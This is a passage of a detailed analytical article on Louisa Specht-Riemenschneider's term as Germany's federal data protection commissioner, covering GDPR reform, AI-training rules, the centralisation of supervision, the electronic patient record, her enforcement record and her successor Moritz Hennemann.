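The definition drew the strongest criticism because the whole GDPR depends on it. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, said it attacked the core of European data protection law and went beyond the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, according to heise online's *Meike Kamp*. The court had held in September 2025 that coded data are not necessarily personal for a recipient who cannot decode them, so the dispute is partly about how much further the Commission went. Barczentewicz, commenting on an earlier leaked draft in *Leaked GDPR reform*, instead criticised the authorities, which in his view had been pushing to treat almost any data as personal and so claim jurisdiction over virtually all of it.

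The DSK, in which Specht-Riemenschneider was one of many members, responded to the Commission's proposals on 12 December 2025. Kamp, its chair at the time, said in the press release that many of them were not thought through and created new legal uncertainty (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2025). The DSK also found the time pressure inappropriate for changes as fundamental as a new definition of personal data. It wanted manufacturers to share responsibility for their products, so that small firms would no longer be solely responsible for software they cannot change.

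The DSK wanted lawmakers to go further than the Commission on AI by creating specific legal bases for developing, training and operating it. Organisations would have to tell people expressly when they process their data with AI. If fulfilling someone's rights took disproportionate technical effort, other safeguards would have to compensate. The demand for legal bases matches her October slides, but it is a joint position and can't be credited to her alone.

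The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion in February 2026. They supported many of the simplifications but warned that other changes would weaken fundamental rights and create uncertainty, according to the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK)'s *Europäischer Datenschutzausschuss legt Stellungnahme zum Digitalen Omnibus vor* (2026). Tobias Keber, the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg and the DSK's new chair, added an objection that also applies to Specht-Riemenschneider's proposal. He said rules on AI would bring more legal certainty but considerably strain the GDPR's technology neutrality. The separate regulation she mentioned in her keynote would avoid this but would add yet another EU law on data.

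When she presented her last activity report in 2026, she said the Omnibus contained nothing of what mattered in data protection law, heise online reported. She criticised the lack of action on the mass trade in personal data and on the outdated ePrivacy Directive, the EU law behind the cookie banners. Her criticism was too sweeping on AI training, where the Commission had proposed an explicit rule and a right to object, much as she had wanted, but it was fairer on the rest of her programme. Allowing AI training without the bans and the stricter consent rules gives companies the part they had asked for and leaves out what she wanted in return.

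The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a running collection of articles from the news site netzpolitik.org, sums it up as more AI training and less data protection. Shortly before, the member states had seemed set to adopt what critics call a blanket permission for AI training. The privacy organisation noyb and its founder Max Schrems warned that this would mainly benefit large US companies. In June the Council had also planned to delete a proposed article that might have ended cookie banners in Europe, the only proposal in the package aimed mainly at making users' lives easier. In early October the camps in the European Parliament were far from agreement. The Council and Parliament must still agree on a common text, and until they do, the company in the example has to rely on the current GDPR.

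### Who should supervise companies?

Clearer rules help less if each state authority interprets them differently. In their 2025 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised to centralise data protection supervision of businesses at the federal commissioner's office (BfDI) "in the interest of the economy". They also wanted to make the commissioner responsible for data use. Specht-Riemenschneider said in April 2025 that she was prepared for both. She was expressing willingness more than campaigning for the changes. She added that advice works only if an authority takes enforcement seriously.

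In the October 2024 interview, she had said that incompatible software and staff shortages in health offices had nothing to do with data protection. She had also given opponents of the plan a good argument by saying that the authorities in the DSK agreed in the great majority of cases. If they mostly agree, a merger would add less uniformity than its supporters expect. However, AI is one of the areas where they have disagreed, as Hamburg's paper on language models showed.

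Keber called centralisation the wrong approach, because small companies need advice nearby. Dachwitz (2025) reported in *Kommt der Kahlschlag?* that Kamp thought a single authority would be easier to put under pressure. Kamp and her colleagues in Hamburg and Hesse proposed letting the DSK take binding decisions and giving it a permanent office at the BfDI. Frederick Richter, who heads the Foundation for Data Protection, was more critical of the existing system and spoke of overburdened regional supervision and inconsistent interpretation.

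They also disagreed about how many staff the BfDI would need. The three state commissioners put the workload at about 70,000 cases a year and estimated that the BfDI would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900. Specht-Riemenschneider told netzpolitik.org in a 2025 interview that it would need a high two-digit to low three-digit number of additional posts. Dachwitz (2026) cites both figures in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*. With 470 new posts, each would handle about 150 cases a year, compared with about 470 cases each if there were only 150 new posts. She may have had a smaller transfer in mind, since the government had not yet chosen a model. Otherwise her figure would require very large savings from centralisation or much less work on each case.

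The cabinet chose the most far-reaching model on 2 December 2026, two months after she had left. Its two-page paper of key points would move the supervision of business to the BfDI "as completely as possible". The states would keep their own public bodies and the non-commercial private sector, such as clubs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln*, lists the other main points:

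- The Bundestag would elect a president of the authority and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, a vice-president.
- The BfDI would also have the task of enabling data use, and its name would reflect this.
- An advisory board from business, labour, research and civil society would alert it to new developments but stay out of its daily work.
- The DSK would get a basis in statute and an office at the BfDI.

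The paper is not yet a bill. It gives no staff figure and makes everything subject to funding. The federal and state governments had agreed in December 2025 to carry out a reform by the end of 2027, and a BfDI spokesperson considered a transfer feasible from 2028.

Bitkom's *Bündelung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026) welcomed the plan. The state authorities called it legally untenable and expensive, and warned of uncertainty during the transition. The government believes it can pass the law without the Bundesrat's consent, because the constitution lets the federation legislate on economic matters. In July the Bundesrat had introduced a rival bill, which would keep the state authorities but make one authority's findings on a case binding on all the others. That would deal with contradictory decisions at lower cost, although companies might then seek out the most lenient authority first. German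 law does not sharply define what counts as commercial, so under the federal plan a sports club that also runs a restaurant, for example, could end up with two supervisors.

The key points leave out the coalition leaders' July 2026 agreement to lobby the EU to exempt small and medium-sized companies from the GDPR altogether. Dachwitz (2026) pointed out in *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* that these make up more than 99 per cent of German companies. Keber objected that a small health company may hold large amounts of highly sensitive data while a craftsman's business holds hardly any. Under Specht-Riemenschneider's scheme, the rules would have depended on what a company does with the data, so a five-person start-up training a model on patient records would have faced the same permissions and bans as a large corporation doing so.

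## How did civil society, industry and fellow regulators react?

The first protest came before Specht-Riemenschneider was named and concerned her predecessor, Ulrich Kelber. His term ended in early January 2024. He could have served another and wanted to, but his own party, the Social Democrats, reportedly refused him one, according to LTO's *Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider soll neue Datenschutzbeauftragte werden* (2024). The governing parties had no successor ready, so the president of the Bundestag asked him to carry on for up to six months.

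*Checks and Balances* (Fox, 2024), an editorial in a German data protection journal, accused the coalition of haggling over who would succeed Kelber, a competent but inconvenient inspector. The same coalition had promised in 2021 to strengthen the federal commissioner's supervision. Fox also noted that Kelber's list of formal complaints and warnings to federal agencies had shrunk from ten pages to just under three within a year, and took this as proof that supervision works.

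In April two negotiators, Konstantin Kuhle of the liberal FDP and Konstantin von Notz of the Greens, settled on Specht-Riemenschneider. Marco Buschmann, the FDP justice minister at the time, called her an excellent choice, and the party's digital policy spokesman expected "new impulses" on data protection and data use, as LTO reported. In heise online's *Missing link*, an interview published after he left, Kelber called her "an absolute expert" and said he would give her no advice in public. In SVRV (2024), the consumer advisory council also congratulated her warmly and praised her as an outstanding chair, but its members were her former colleagues.

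The Bundestag elected Specht-Riemenschneider by 476 votes to 100, with 70 abstentions, according to Aussiedlerbote's *German Parliament Chooses Specht-Riemenschneider as New Data Protection Officer*. Kelber's extended term ended in early July and she took office on 3 September, so Germany had no commissioner for about eight weeks. heise online had pointed out that a senior civil servant would run the authority during such a gap, without the commissioner's powers at European level. When she resigned in 2026, she said the post must not be vacant "even for a moment".

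### What industry hoped for

On the day the cabinet nominated Specht-Riemenschneider, Bitkom (2024) said that companies needed guidance on how to develop data-driven products lawfully, and that 83 per cent of them saw data protection requirements as the greatest obstacle to digitisation. When she took office, Bitkom (2024) called for a "readjustment" of data protection, especially for AI.

On 10 April 2025, the day Specht-Riemenschneider presented her first activity report, Bitkom (2025) praised an "urgently needed" change of perspective in her first months, which gave equal attention to data protection and responsible data use. Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, also welcomed the new coalition's plans, published the day before, to add data use to the commissioner's title and bring supervision together at the BfDI. Bitkom hoped that the planned switch from consent to a right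 of objection for state services would become a model for the private sector.

The praise was therefore partly for her and partly for a government programme that went further than anything she had proposed. Despite the praise, Bitkom was still reporting just before she left office that data protection held up AI in half of companies. She could hardly have changed that in two years, since state authorities supervise most companies.

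### What data protection advocates said

The news site netzpolitik.org, which campaigns for digital rights, saw her as a champion of innovation-minded data protection who was readier than Kelber to compromise on digital health, but it did not treat her as an opponent. In *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt*, Dachwitz also credited her with insisting that gaps in protection be closed, regularly citing the site's investigations of data brokers, and calling for a federal transparency act.

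Much of the other criticism from this side was aimed at governments rather than her. The state authorities fought the coalition's plan to centralise supervision, which she was willing to carry out. In May 2026 they criticised a government bill on health data in a statement published by Datenschutzkonferenz (2026). They doubted that insured people consent freely if their health insurer offers money for it or threatens disadvantages, and they saw no need for insurers to collect data from unspecified third parties.

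Like the European Data Protection Board, Specht-Riemenschneider held that companies may train AI models on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest if they carefully balance the interests first. The medical booking platform Doctolib and eBay were among the first to do so. heise online noted that data protection experts criticised the practice because it was unclear whether it met the GDPR's requirements.

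### The electronic patient record

The contrast with Kelber is clearest on the electronic patient record, which holds doctors' letters, test results and prescriptions and is meant to cover a person's whole life. Inserting a patient's insurance card into a reader normally gives the practice, hospital or pharmacy access for up to 90 days. Germany introduced the record in 2021 for those who asked for it, and Kelber's critics and supporters agreed that hardly anyone did. The coalition then switched to an opt-out system, in which people get a record unless they object.

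Kelber opposed the switch. He said in a radio interview, summarised in *Datenschutzexperte*, that it conveyed distrust of patients, as if the state had to force them to accept what was good for them. He wanted only non-sensitive data to enter the record automatically. He thought anything about HIV, abortions or mental illness should require the patient's consent, according to PTA IN LOVE's *Appell an Versicherte*. In heise online's *Kelber on patient files*, he also called it a mistake to reduce patients' control over who sees what and to give up individual encryption.

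Specht-Riemenschneider accepted the opt-out and focused on its conditions. Before the launch she called for better information about how to object, according to *Datenschützerin*. In April 2025 she told the public, "Decide informed and decide for yourselves." By then she saw no major obstacles left. She thanked the Chaos Computer Club, the hackers' association, for exposing a security hole and reminded the insurers of their duty to inform their members. She also noted that the Federal Office for Information Security, not she, decided whether the record was secure.

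Under Kelber's rule, a psychiatrist's letter about a man's treatment for depression would stay out of his record until he agreed. Under the opt-out, it can go in unless he objects, and his dentist may be able to read it unless he has restricted access, which he can do in his insurer's app if he has the app and knows about the setting. In her own authority's survey, only 36 per cent knew that they could delete documents themselves, so "decide for yourselves" was a lot to expect of people. On the other hand, a doctor may find it useful in an emergency to see which antidepressant he takes, and an opt-in record had already failed once.

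Her choice differed less from Kelber's than it appears. Parliament had decided on the opt-out before she took office. It had also abolished the veto that the BfDI and the information security office once held over the record's design, so she could only be consulted. Kelber had used that veto several times, once to block a way of redeeming electronic prescriptions that would have let pharmacies look up a stranger's medicines with only an insurance number.

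She asked for the veto back after an incident in April 2025, and so came round to Kelber's position on this point. According to heise online's *ePA shortcomings*, a whistleblower who worked for a service provider to the insurers had lodged an objection to someone else's record with the insurer Barmer. The form required a name and a signature but not the insurance number. Since an objection is supposed to lead to deletion, a stranger might have been able to delete a patient's record. Barmer disputed this and said the person concerned had helped. The BfDI investigated, and its spokesperson cited the loss of the veto as one reason for such incidents.

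Specht-Riemenschneider and Kelber still interpreted similar objection rates in opposite ways. Her survey found that 7 per cent had objected and 85 per cent wanted to keep their record, as Projekt 29's *Elektronische Patientenakte bekannt aber noch nicht verstanden* reports, and she spoke of great interest. In heise online's *Sharp reckoning on the ePA*, Kelber put objections at five to ten per cent, called that unusually high for an opt-out, and said committed opponents were at least as numerous as active users. That comparison depends on the share of active users, which he put at between 3 and 12 per cent, and at 12 per cent they would outnumber the opponents.

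Kelber's more serious complaint was that the companies running the system, including IBM, hold the keys to the encrypted data. He feared that US law could oblige IBM to hand data to American authorities, a risk that better information for patients does not reduce.

Outside health, Kelber and Specht-Riemenschneider differed less than their reputations suggest. Kelber told heise online that his authority had advised the German mobile operators on TrustPid, an identifier for online advertising now called Utiq. The operators were open about their plans and changed a lot. He still thought the product unnecessary, but his authority judged it lawful. This is close to what Specht-Riemenschneider later called enabling data protection.

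### Was she lenient?

Specht-Riemenschneider was ready to compromise on the patient record, but she was stricter in enforcement. In June 2025 she fined Vodafone a total of €45 million. The company had not properly checked its partner agencies, and some of their staff had invented or altered contracts at customers' expense. Its weak identity checks also meant strangers could access customers' eSIMs, the digital version of SIM cards. She supervised telecommunications directly, so this case is the best single indication of how she treated companies when she had power over them.

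One large fine does not establish a pattern of strict enforcement, though. In 2025 the authority carried out 80 on-site and 40 written inspections, and counted 129 supervisory measures in all. It received 11,824 complaints and enquiries, a third more than the year before, according to heise online. The authority was busy, but judging whether it was strict would require knowing how many violations it found and what it did about each.

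Specht-Riemenschneider inherited a dispute over the federal government's Facebook page from Kelber. In February 2023 he had ordered the government's press office to close the page, saying the office could not run it lawfully. He later said that Meta, Facebook's owner, had falsely told the government before the order that his authority was refusing to talk. The press office went to court. Specht-Riemenschneider did not drop the case when she took over, and in July 2025 the administrative court in Cologne ruled against her authority. It held that Meta alone, not the press office, had to obtain users' consent to the cookies in question.

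Specht-Riemenschneider did not quietly drop the case in her first week, as a lenient commissioner could have. But she sounded less certain than Kelber about the underlying question. In her 2025 keynote she asked whether authorities can still do their job of informing the public if they stay off social networks, and said they could be present there lawfully.

Specht-Riemenschneider strongly criticised data brokers but had few means to act against them. She said that where legal assistance agreements with the United States are missing or unused, all she can do is say "We don't think that's good." She therefore welcomed the growing number of people suing for damages, since private claims can add to what an authority achieves. She was even reconsidering whether such claims might make sense against federal authorities.

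She was harshest towards the state. In October 2024, within two months of taking office, Specht-Riemenschneider (2024) sent an open letter on the reform of intelligence law to the head of the Chancellery and the ministers of the interior, justice, defence and economics. By the time she presented her report for 2025, the next government was planning to give the intelligence services more powers while removing them from the BfDI's supervision. She called this "complete nonsense" and argued that deep intrusions into people's rights are justified only if someone effectively checks them. She also did not believe that her authority got in the way of the Federal Intelligence Service (BND), which she said had 6500 employees while her authority managed with three.

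She also objected to a bill that would make internet providers store IP addresses, which can identify a connection, for three months. The EU's Court of Justice had allowed such storage only for as long as absolutely necessary, and she thought the government had not shown why it needed three months. She said the breadth of the new security powers had reached an intensity that she did "not consider permissible in this country". Her predecessor, Kelber, had made similar arguments about surveillance.

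### The succession

The new coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats took almost three months to agree on her successor, according to heise online's *New Federal Data Protection Officer found*. It chose Moritz Hennemann, her co-author on *Datenrealpolitik*. Rath (2026), in *Neuer Datenschutzbeauftragter*, called him "Mr. Moderat" and noted that the office had often gone to politicians. Hennemann was the second professor in a row to hold it. Dachwitz pointed out that the coalition had neither advertised the post nor used any other open procedure to fill it.

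The Bundestag elected him by 391 votes to 122, with 77 abstentions. He received about 66 per cent of the votes cast, compared with 74 per cent for her in 2024. The difference is little evidence about her, since a new parliament was voting and the Christian Democrats had proposed him. The choice of candidate is better evidence, because both coalitions, which between them included the FDP, the Greens, the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats, chose a law professor who regards the use of data as something to organise.

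His first statements, at a press conference on 6 October 2026 and in the Bundestag's digital committee the next day, allow a comparison:

| Subject | Specht-Riemenschneider | Hennemann in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | Lawmakers should say which uses they permit and which they ban | Lawmakers should define more clearly which processing they want and which they don't |
| Supervision of business | Prepared to take it over | Finds this "expedient" and expects more staff for it |
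| Data brokers | Wanted action against the unlawful mass trade in data | Considers many of their business models unlawful; suggests tighter rules on data leaving the EU |
| Loss of intelligence oversight | "Complete nonsense" | Shares her constitutional concerns; calls the loss painful but a matter for lawmakers |
| Digital Omnibus | Contained nothing of what mattered | Expressly welcomes the debate |
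| Freedom of information | Wanted a federal transparency act | Open to more precise exceptions for security and the military; warns against going further |

He kept her approach, in almost the same words. Beck-aktuell's *Neuer Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2026) reported that he told the press an authority should not only say what isn't possible, but above all what is possible and how. His priorities no longer include health and security, and are now modernising the state, digital sovereignty (less dependence on foreign technology) and early advice on leaps in technology, above all AI.

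His attitude to reform is the larger change. He had welcomed the Digital Omnibus in a newspaper article in late 2025, and in office he expressed "great understanding" for revising the GDPR after ten years. He would like duties to depend on risk, with lighter rules for activities that use little data and possibly stricter ones where fundamental rights are especially at stake, according to beck-aktuell's *Neuer BfDI stellt Arbeitsagenda vor* (2026). This is compatible with her scheme of permissions and bans, but a government could more easily adopt only the lighter rules.

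Hennemann hopes the reform will remove the legal uncertainty around AI training, as Dachwitz noted in *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*. Kelber, by contrast, attacked the Omnibus for turning AI training into a general legal basis even for highly sensitive data. That overstates the proposal, which would still require companies to balance interests. Hennemann also wants limits on AI, which needs stop signs too, according to the headline of dpa-AFX's *Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2026), but he has not yet said where he would put them.
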